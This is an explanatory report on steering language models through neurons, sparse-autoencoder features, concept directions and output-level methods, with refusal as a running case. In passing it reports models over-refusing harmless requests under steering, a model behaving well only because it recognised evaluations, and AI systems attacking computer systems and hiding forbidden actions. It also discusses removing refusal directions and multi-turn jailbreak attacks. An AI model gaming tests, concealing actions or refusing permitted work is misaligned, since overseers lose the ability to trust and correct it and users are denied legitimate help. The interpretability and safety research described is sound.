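# Choosing the level of abstraction at which to intervene on model behavior

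## What are the levels, and what would make one better than another?

A large language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. After training one, a developer can change its behavior by intervening at several levels. Some methods alter small parts of the network, some alter the internal pattern that represents a whole idea, such as honesty or refusal, and others work only on the text the model produces. Which of these levels safety work should rely on is an open question.

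Suppose a developer finds that her model misleads users. When a shopper asks whether a heater has a known fault, the model truthfully replies that it passed every required inspection but leaves out the recall. The developer could find the few units in the network that become active when the model misleads, and reduce their activity. She could find how the network represents honesty and push every reply in that direction. Or she could train the model on a few thousand honest answers and add a filter that blocks misleading ones before users see them. The easiest option is to write "do not mislead the user" above every conversation, and any method that takes more work should perform better than that.

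### What there is to change inside a model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. They carry a lot of information about what the model is doing, but a human reader cannot understand them in their raw form, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

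Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token has one running list of numbers, a vector, that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector is the residual stream. A typical layer adds to it in two ways. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward part (also called the MLP) contains thousands of neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector of its own, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires on this token. If h is the residual stream as it enters a layer, then on the way out it is

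h + (what attention adds) + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where each w is a neuron's fixed vector and each a is its firing strength.

The w's are weights, which are set during training and stay the same whatever the user types. The a's are activations, which change with every token. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Every copy of the model therefore includes an edit to the weights, while an edit to the activations lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it.

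### Three levels, with prompting as the comparison

At the feature level, a developer acts on individual neurons or sparse features. Sparse features are entries in a large dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few such entries. At the concept level, the developer acts on a direction in the residual stream, or a small group of directions, that researchers take to represent a whole concept. A common way to find such a direction is to subtract the model's average activations on examples without the concept from its average on examples with it.

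The output level covers fine-tuning on example answers, changing the probabilities of particular tokens, and filtering finished text. Fine-tuning belongs here even though it alters weights throughout the network, because the developer specifies only what good text looks like and doesn't choose which internal parts change to produce it.

Prompting (giving the model a written instruction) belongs to none of the three. It is the standard comparison method because it needs no training and no access to the model's internals.

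The line between the feature level and the concept level is thinner than the names suggest. Someone who steers a model, meaning that they change its activations while it runs, usually does so by adding a vector v at some chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αv

That formula works the same way whether v is a neuron's output vector, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, or the difference between two averages. The same is true of ablation, which removes a component from the activations instead of adding one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal research notes, accordingly treats dictionary features and directions found with labeled examples as the same kind of object.

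Sparse autoencoder features and concept directions differ in how researchers find the vector and what they take it to mean. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without anyone naming a concept, and researchers label them afterwards, usually by looking at the text on which each feature fires most strongly. To find a concept direction, researchers first choose a concept, such as honesty, then collect honest and dishonest examples and compute the difference between the model's activations on the two sets. A sparse feature can therefore be mislabeled, while a concept direction can capture anything else that separates the two sets, such as length or tone.

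A feature's label is a guess about what the vector does until someone intervenes and checks. The Anthropic researchers asked a model for the color of grass and examined two features that fired on the word "green" and raised the probability of green-related tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other left it unchanged. The second feature turned out to deal with the numerical codes that web pages use for colors, and suppressing it changed the answer only when the question asked for green's code. The researchers also assembled ten groups of similar-looking features and had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, guess from the standard descriptions which feature in each group would change a given answer. It scored 0.446 on a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing would average 0.5. Adding information about which later features each candidate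 feeds into improved the score to 0.355. These groups were deliberately hard, so the scores do not describe the typical feature.

### The other meaning of "level"

So far "level" has meant the place where an intervention acts. It can also mean how abstractly the developer describes the target. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that specifies the same trait in three degrees of detail. For autonomy, the broadest target is to express autonomy at all, the next is to express it by presenting decisions as self-made, and the narrowest is to use the word "self-authored". The developer with the misleading model can likewise aim for honesty, for admitting known faults when a customer asks, or for the sentence "this product has been recalled".

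Part of the confusion comes from two different uses of a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Xu and colleagues apply the scheme to descriptions of the target. An earlier paper on representation engineering, discussed below, applied it to the network's internals.

"Level" can mean where a developer intervenes or how specific the target is. It helps to keep "level" for the first meaning and call the second "granularity." A developer can choose the two independently, since she can use either a prompt or a steering vector to target honesty or one particular word. But they interact in practice, since Xu and colleagues found that control often weakens as the target gets more specific. The claim that "high-level control works better" could refer to either meaning, and evidence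 for one reading does not carry over to the other.

### Bottom-up and top-down

The feature and concept levels grew out of two research programs with different ideas about how to understand a network. The older one is mechanistic interpretability. In its ambitious form, it aims to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode (*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, 2024). Researchers work from the bottom up, explaining the parts first and then the behavior they produce together. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) contrast this reverse engineering, which starts with components and looks for their roles, with concept-based interpretability, which starts with roles and looks for the components that fill them.

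Zou, Phan and colleagues named the second program in *Representation Engineering* (2023). They drew on a dispute in neuroscience over whether to explain thought through connections between individual neurons or through patterns of activity across whole populations, and they took the population side. In their view, a concept such as honesty deserves study as a unit in its own right, just as a complex physical system can need laws that nobody would guess from its particles. The method has two steps, which the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) calls reading and control. Researchers first locate the concept by giving the model contrasting inputs, then modify the concept's representation to change behavior.

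Zou and colleagues also had practical evidence. Their methods raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over asking the model directly. That was a large gain for 2023, but it is only indirect evidence about lying, because a model can also fail these questions out of ignorance. Their case against the bottom-up program was weaker. They correctly noted that tracing circuits (the connections between parts that together perform some task) took a lot of manual work. They also argued that no account based purely on circuits could be right, because networks often keep working after researchers remove entire layers. But a network with redundant circuits for the same job would also keep working.

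Bottom-up researchers also ran into problems. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists three observations that drove the field away from neurons: a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to spread over many neurons. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because of the first observation, hoping to find units that respond to more closely related inputs than neurons do.

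That diagnosis is now in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one language model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job in each direction of firing. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He offers the argument as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on the threshold for what counts as one job. Even if he is right, a readable neuron is not necessarily useful for controlling the model. Shone and Dunlap, who also think neurons are more readable than their reputation suggests, found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many of them.

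Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from full reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, Google DeepMind's team said it would work on problems with measurable benefits and try the simplest methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and came to think they were good for discovering things nobody was looking for. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for it instead.

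Anthropic followed a year later, on December 3, 2026, with *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey explained that the company's team had long aimed to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how they interact. Over the previous year, its priorities had shifted toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes model cognition "at different levels of abstraction". Part of the reason was that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what was going on inside the model at the time. Another reason was that checking a model's text catches less when less of its reasoning appears there. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing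 out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about reading a model's internals, to monitor it or to find out why it misbehaved, so they don't establish that concept-level control is better. A direction that reliably detects deception might still be a poor means of preventing it.

### What a good intervention has to do

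Strength of control is how much the intervention changes the target behavior. For the misleading model, this is how much the intervention lowers the rate of misleading answers, and whether it lowers the rate more than a written instruction would.

Specificity is the extent to which an intervention changes only its target. Any other change in behavior or ability is a side effect. For example, an intervention that makes the misleading model honest might also make it worse at arithmetic, or cause it to over-refuse, which means turning down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

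Side effects can also make a measurement unreliable. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, it measured a 0% rate of misaligned behavior. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Google DeepMind reports that the rate rose to roughly 8% after Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness. How well that figure reflects the model's behavior in situations it takes to be real depends on the vector's specificity. If subtracting the vector disturbed anything besides the awareness of being tested, that disturbance may have caused some of the failures. Google DeepMind's team calls ruling this out a core difficulty.

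An intervention is robust to rewording if its effect holds when the same request is phrased differently, translated into another language, or placed inside a long story. An intervention tuned on questions about heaters may have no effect on questions about loans.

Persistence is how much of the effect remains after further training, which developers do routinely and their customers often do. It means something slightly different at each level. Further training can overwrite a behavior that earlier fine-tuning put into the weights. It leaves a steering vector intact, because the developer adds the vector from outside, but it may change the network so that the vector no longer represents the same concept. A separate filter also stays unchanged, though the text it screens may change.

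Safety needs all of these together because it is easy to pass one test by failing another. For example, a model can avoid misleading anyone by producing gibberish. Turning up α in the steering formula will often strengthen control but damage fluency, so a study that reports only control can make almost any vector look good. Xu and colleagues guard against this by scoring the target concept, instruction-following and fluency from 0 to 4 and taking the harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one score is low. Scores of 4, 4 and 1 have an arithmetic mean of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2. However, their score does not cover further training.

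Averages also overstate how well a safeguard works against people trying to get around it. If an intervention holds for 95% of wordings, a user who tries twenty, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once. A customer who fine-tunes the model on a few thousand sales scripts may also bring the misleading answers back unintentionally, even if the model passed every test at release.

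## How does changing neurons or sparse features control behavior?

A developer who wants to change a small part of a model can act on its neurons or on sparse features, which require training a second network first. From about 2023, most researchers preferred sparse features because single neurons seemed to mix too many concepts to be worth editing. In late 2026, several groups concluded that neurons had been usable all along.

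### A neuron as a steering vector with a gate

On every token a neuron reads the residual stream h, computes a single number a, and adds a times its fixed output vector w. In most current language models, a is the product of two readings:

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

Here g and u are fixed lists of weights, and g · h is large when the residual stream points in the same direction as g. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks strongly negative ones to nearly zero, so the first factor works like a gate, and the neuron adds almost nothing when g · h is strongly negative. When g · h is large and positive, u · h determines how much of w the neuron adds, and if u · h is negative the neuron subtracts w instead.

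A neuron's effect follows the steering formula h′ = h + αv, except that the network computes the strength α from the context. Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

A developer can scale a neuron's activation a or set it to zero. This keeps the neuron's gate, so the edit has an effect only on tokens where the neuron would have fired anyway. She can also bypass the gate by adding the neuron's output vector w at every token, at a strength she chooses, whether or not the neuron would have fired.

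The website *Neuron Persona Library* shows what happens without the gate. It pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in the model Qwen3-8B up and then down, asking "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, just under 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

These pushes were large. The added vector started at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream and was reduced only when the reply was incoherent. Adding one neuron's vector at such strengths can take over a model's behavior, but that reveals little about what the neuron does at its ordinary strength. The experiment also used only one question, and under strong pushes about a third of the replies changed when the same prompt was run in a different batch. The clear personas were more stable, and 536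 of 580 reappeared in reruns.

### Why researchers left neurons

Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* gives a typical example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to unrelated inputs. The neuron, from a small language model, fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A developer who suppressed it to stop the model from inventing citations might also damage the model's Korean.

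The leading explanation was superposition. A network that must represent more concepts than it has neurons can give each concept its own direction across several neurons and let those directions overlap a little. For example, two neurons could represent five concepts at evenly spaced angles around a circle, with each neuron involved in nearly every concept. The overlap causes interference. If the two concepts on either side of a third are active together, their sum points in the third's direction. The network can tolerate this if most concepts are absent from most texts, because such collisions are then rare. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of the research, describes a small network that Anthropic trained to remember 400 features with only 30 neurons, so the features had to share neurons.

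Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* points out that superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but a network with enough neurons to give each concept its own could also have polysemantic neurons if its concepts lie along directions that don't line up with single neurons. In both cases, the concepts would still exist as directions, and the practical problem would be to find them.

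### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for those directions. Researchers run the model on a lot of text and record its activations h at one place, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. An encoder turns each h into one score per dictionary entry, and a sparsity rule keeps only the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(Wh + b)

A decoder then tries to rebuild h from the few features that remain:

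ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a feature's fixed vector, and each f is how strongly that feature fires on this token. Training adjusts W, b, c and the d's to make the squared distance between h and ĥ as small as possible. Other designs replace the TopK rule with a penalty on the sum of the f's, also to keep most of them at zero. The error, e = h − ĥ, is the part of h that the dictionary doesn't capture.

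*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak et al., 2024) used the TopK design on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The dictionary had 24,576 features, eight for each dimension of the residual stream, and 32 of them could be active on any token.

To label a feature, researchers usually have a language model describe what the passages that make it fire have in common. They check the description by having a model use it to predict where the feature will fire in new text. The results depend on which model writes the description. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three models and found that the average correlation between predicted and actual firing was 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1's descriptions and 0.19 for QwQ-32B's.

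To control behavior, a developer can clamp a feature, which means fixing its strength at some value s whatever the text is. If she changes only feature j, and puts the error e back in afterwards, everything else cancels out:

h′ = h + (s − fⱼ)dⱼ

Clamping is therefore steering with a strength that varies from token to token. If s is 12, clamping adds 7dⱼ at a token where the feature's activation is already 5, and 12dⱼ at a token where the feature is inactive. She could instead add the same αdⱼ at every token, which is the plain steering formula.

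Suppressing a feature by setting s to 0 subtracts fⱼdⱼ, which is zero on tokens where the feature is inactive. Suppression therefore doesn't affect unrelated text as long as the feature is inactive there, whereas clamping the feature to a high value changes the activations on every token of every conversation, even in text such as arithmetic.

Both operations rely on the assumption that more of a vector means more of the same concept. As a counterexample, Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task but, added together, steer toward an unrelated one. Because Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, they aren't evidence that ordinary features do, but they show that a developer can't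 safely infer a feature's effect at one strength from testing it at another.

### The return to neurons

Cammarata now thinks superposition is the wrong explanation for neurons' bad reputation. If it were the right one, researchers would need something like an SAE. The evidence he rejects includes some of his own. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image model, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. When he looked again, he found that no later neuron reads that combination back out.

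He blames InceptionV1's messy last layer on its architecture. Retraining the model at the same size and on the same data, but with improvements engineers later made for other reasons, raised the share of interpretable neurons in that layer from almost none to 99–100%. He attributes most of the remaining oddities to how neurons develop during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which seem unrelated to anyone who sees only the trained neuron.

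Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron adds when it fires, rather than what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both on a question about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel (John the Evangelist). The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by those inputs, and the automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them.

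A neuron that adds only one idea each time it fires may still add that idea in very different contexts. Editing the John neuron to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking tools, for example, could also weaken its knowledge of the Gospels. A neuron can also add w in one context and subtract it in another. The 1% figure means that each firing is readable, but a neuron can still have more than one use.

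Their companion study tests control more directly. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons in open-weight models, based on the passages that made the neurons fire, their automated descriptions and readouts of their output vectors. The vectors chosen this way steered the models about as well as trained methods did, without labeled examples or a second network. They also helped an auditor find behaviors that fine-tuning had hidden in a model. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled data. Since neurons didn't control behavior any better than the alternatives, the case for using them here is that they are already present and require few extra resources.

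*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces which parts of a model produce a given answer and finds that an account based on neurons is as sparse as one based on SAE features. On a grammar task, changing about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behavior.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) makes the broadest claims. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons in each layer into groups ("experts") and sends each token to only a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one that far outweighed the rest.

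Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A model that saw only the description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. When the neuron was removed, activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage in the range where it fires strongly. In the most convincing test, a model working from a description could write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, and the descriptions are most precise for strong firings.

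All of Goodfire's sparsity figures come from that one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons on each token, but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The paper also found that Goodfire had left one always-active expert untouched. Counting that expert raises the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router had already sorted the tokens, but inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on the model Goodfire used.

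A model needs 286,000 neurons per token to predict all text nearly as well as before, which is too many to inspect by hand. But a particular behavior may depend on far fewer, as in the grammar task, so the count is stronger evidence against the claim that networks are simple than against editing neurons.

Older evidence also counts against neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that directions combining many neurons explain the image model AlexNet better than single neurons do. However, AlexNet dates from 2012, and Cammarata's account predicts untidy neurons in old architectures.

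Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps. She thinks the residual stream stores extra features in superposition but MLP neurons don't, because the residual stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference noise. If she is right, a developer could sensibly use neurons inside the MLP layers and a learned dictionary for the residual stream. Her post relies on toy models and indirect evidence, so her view is more a prediction than a finding.

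### Refusal as a test case

Refusal is a useful test case because it is easy to measure. In an early neuron-level study, *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after safety training and looked for the neurons whose activations had changed most. Copying the trained activations of about 5% of neurons into the model without safety training recovered about 90% of the safety improvement. This narrowed the search, and at the time it looked like strong evidence that safety depends on a small part of the network. But Llama 2 7B, a typical model of the period, has about 350,000 neurons, so 5% is more than 17,000, too many for a person to read and understand the edit.

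Researchers have made much smaller edits using sparse features. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions with 100% accuracy, but a harmful framing cut that to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. When researchers suppressed one refusal feature, accuracy rose back to 93%. The model could evidently still answer the questions, and activity in this one feature caused most of the drop in accuracy. Picking one of two options is a narrow task, so the result doesn't show how many features are involved when the model writes a full refusal.

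O'Brien and colleagues tried the reverse, amplifying a feature to make a model refuse more. They ran one plainly dangerous request through Phi-3 Mini and found fewer than 100 features that fired on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped the activations of candidates from this group to 12 and measured refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a benchmark that mixes safe and unsafe requests. Several features increased refusal, and they chose feature 22373, which had the strongest and most consistent effect. The table compares clamping this feature with a written instruction to consider safety before responding. In the multi-turn attacks, an automated attacker works toward a harmful request over several messages.

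| O'Brien and colleagues, Phi-3 Mini | Refuses unsafe prompts | Refuses safe prompts | Multi-turn attacks that succeed | General knowledge (MMLU) | Grade-school math (GSM8K) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Written instruction | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
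| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

A feature found with a single request strengthened refusal across many kinds of harm, but the side effects were severe. At the higher setting, the model refused more than two-thirds of harmless WildGuard requests and scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, a four-option test. The model never refused an MMLU question, so over-refusal does not explain the lost accuracy.

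The written instruction had almost no effect on knowledge or math and stopped slightly more of the multi-turn attacks than either clamp did, but it was much weaker on single unsafe prompts. It also made the model refuse more harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. On these questions in XSTest, another benchmark, the refusal rate rose from 21.6% to 55.2%, higher than with either clamp.

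O'Brien and colleagues suspect that refusal features are entangled with general ability. The clamp itself may also do damage, because it holds the feature at 12 through every step of a math problem, where the feature would normally be inactive or nearly so. A constant push of that size could disturb the computation whatever the feature represents. If so, clamping only on suspicious requests would do less damage. Suppressing a feature, as in the Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment, avoids most of this problem because it changes little when the feature is already inactive.

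### Are the edits small and inspectable?

Working at this level is attractive because a developer can change one item, read what it stands for, and see what happens. But an edit to very few parts can still have very large effects. O'Brien and colleagues fixed one number out of 24,576, and the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by nearly half.

One difficulty with inspection is that the dictionary doesn't capture everything in the model's activations. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated the loss by replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. With the best autoencoders of the time, the model typically predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate relies on extrapolated scaling curves and is two years old. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this loss in Phi-3 Mini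 by adding the reconstruction error back in. But the error has no labels, and if it contains what makes a model mislead its users, the dictionary's features can't be used to find or change it.

The features found also depend on the autoencoder's settings. Weng and colleagues trained several autoencoders on the same layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and counted the features related to pornography, politics, violence or terror. They found 366 with 20 features active at a time, 1,160 with 200, 264 with 1,000, and none with 2,000, even though the last autoencoder reconstructed the activations most accurately. With 200 active features, switching from the MLP output to the residual stream cut the count from 1,160 to 505. Failing to find a safety feature is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

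Dictionaries also split one concept across several features. Across five layers of the same model, Weng and colleagues labeled 309 features as related to pornography, several of them with nearly identical descriptions. Suppressing one would leave the others active. From a single request, O'Brien and colleagues likewise found at least five features that affected refusal. Changing one feature is sometimes enough, as the Claude 3.5 Haiku result shows, but a developer has to try it to find out.

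She also can't rely much on labels to choose the feature, because most describe when a feature fires rather than what it causes, as with the two "green" features in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. O'Brien and colleagues skipped labels for this reason and tested each candidate by clamping it. Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's output vector, which is closer to its effect than a label based on when it fires. The same method could also be applied to sparse features, which have output vectors too, but later layers can still transform what a neuron or feature adds, or leave it unused.

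Finally, an autoencoder learns only from the text that researchers give it. In *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, Goodfire tried different datasets on Llama-3-8B and got the most effective features for chat from a collection of a million chatbot conversations. An autoencoder trained on encyclopedia articles may have no feature for a salesman's half-truth, because the articles may not contain any. Neurons don't have this weakness, because the model's own training determines what activates them and what they affect, but their descriptions still depend on which passages researchers collected.

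## How does changing a whole concept control behavior?

A developer who edits neurons or sparse features has to find the right ones among many thousands. At the concept level, she starts with the concept, then has to choose good examples and decide where and how strongly to apply the direction derived from them.

### From examples to a direction

The developer with the misleading model could take a few hundred customer questions and give each one to the model twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to mislead. Each time she records the residual stream h at the same layer and the same token, usually one of the last tokens before the reply. The concept direction is the difference of means:

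d = (average h on the honest prompts) − (average h on the misleading prompts)

Both sets contain the same questions, so details such as the product's name cancel out. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes an early version of the method that used a single pair of prompts, so any peculiarity of that pair became part of the vector.

The calculation gives a different vector at every layer and token position, and the developer has to choose one. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed candidate refusal vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They tested each candidate on another 32 of each and looked for one that induced refusal when added and suppressed it when removed, while changing little else.

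Whether steering works can depend on the layer. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) tried four layers of Gemma-2-9B. Layer 20, the earliest, was the only one where the text stayed coherent at every strength they tested. At layer 31, steering at 1.5 times the natural difference between the two sets of prompts ruined every reply.

### Adding a direction and projecting it out

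To strengthen the concept, the developer adds the direction at the chosen layer, using the steering formula h′ = h + αd. To remove it, she scales d to length 1 and projects it out:

h′ = h − d(d·h)

The term d·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. It measures how much of d is present in h, and so how strongly the concept is represented at that token. Arditi and colleagues added their vector at one layer but projected it out at every layer, because later layers could otherwise add it back.

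A residual stream with only two numbers shows what projection does. Let h = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The reading along d is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2d = (1.2, 1.6) from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), and the reading becomes 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

Suppose the model also represents politeness, along (1, 0). Its reading is the first number, so when the developer removed the concept along d, she also reduced politeness by 60%, from 2 to 0.8. The loss equals the reading she removed times the overlap between the two directions: 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Adding d with α = 1 also changes politeness, raising its reading from 2 to 2.6. A concept along (0.8, −0.6), at a right angle to d, has a reading of 1 before and after either edit.

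A real residual stream has thousands of numbers, so it has room for many directions at nearly right angles. Related concepts may still overlap. A later section covers how much damage researchers have measured.

Another problem with projection is that it sets the reading to zero on every token, and zero may not be the model's neutral value. If ordinary text has a reading of −1 along d, projecting d out raises that reading to zero. Some methods therefore subtract the direction only where its reading is positive.

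### How much to add, and on which tokens

A strength that works in one model can be far too weak or too strong in another. To make models refuse, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, added vectors of length 1 at a strength of 100 in Gemma-2-9B, 15 in Qwen-7B and 2.5 in Llama-3-8B. Much of the difference comes from the length of the residual stream vector, which varies with depth and between model families. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses α as a fraction of the length of h at each token, so that the same α gives the same relative change at any depth and in any model.

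A developer can also specify where the reading should end up. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares adding a fixed amount with moving each token's reading to a target value s:

h′ = h + (s − d·h)d

This adds less where the concept is already stronger. The formula becomes projection when s = 0, and it has the same form as clamping a sparse feature, but uses the reading d·h instead of the feature's activation.

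Neither approach resembles what a written instruction does inside the model. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had a model write replies under an instruction, then ran the same replies through it without the instruction and subtracted the activations. In replies steered toward sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, the instruction changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. They then trained a replacement that decides from the activations how hard to push on each token:

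h′ = h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, w and b are learned, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The added term works like a simple neuron with z as its output vector. This method outperformed earlier steering methods on three benchmarks, especially when the text had to stay coherent. Steering every token by the same amount therefore seems to waste much of the steering on tokens that don't need it.

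Steering can also stop early. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes schedules that steer only the first few positions or fade out as the reply continues. The shortest schedule steers only the last token of the user's input. This can still affect later tokens, because attention carries information to them from the steered token.

### Directions learned by training

Calculating a difference of means requires no training, but the resulting vector captures every difference between the two sets of examples, including irrelevant ones. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to filter out the irrelevant differences by passing the activations through a sparse autoencoder and keeping only the features that differed most between the sets before computing the means. In Llama-3.1-8B, this improved steering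 for five of six concepts. The share of answers that the vector shifted in the desired direction rose from 14% to 22% for survival instinct but fell from 34% to 32% for refusal. Each concept had only 50 test prompts, so an eight-point gain amounts to four answers, and these are the best results from four filter settings. They are therefore suggestive evidence at best that irrelevant differences weaken the vectors.

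The alternative is to learn the direction by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed. Training starts from some vector and repeatedly adjusts it to bring the steered model's output closer to the desired output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction per concept this way. Each direction makes the model more likely to produce example answers that contain the concept.

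Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that imitating examples is the wrong goal for chat models, whose own training relied on comparisons between better and worse answers. Their method, RePS, uses pairs of answers to the same question, one with the concept and one without, and minimizes

−log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

Δ⁺ measures how much more likely the model is to give the answer with the concept when the vector is added. Δ⁻ measures how much more likely it is to give the ordinary answer when the positive part of the vector is projected out. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so the loss is small only when both quantities are large. Training therefore produces one vector that can both introduce the concept and suppress it. Drawing the strength at random from a set of values made training more stable. For each concept,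 72 pairs were enough.

An earlier method, BiPO, also used pairs, but it scored each answer relative to the unsteered model's own probabilities. Wu and colleagues suspect that this ties the vector too closely to the model's normal behavior. The unsteered model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, for example, so RePS gives such answers extra weight.

A learned direction is the vector that best meets the training goal, so it may steer well even if it doesn't resemble anything the model normally computes. A difference of means at least reflects a difference that occurs in the model's activations, though something other than the intended concept may cause it.

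### Where refusal is represented

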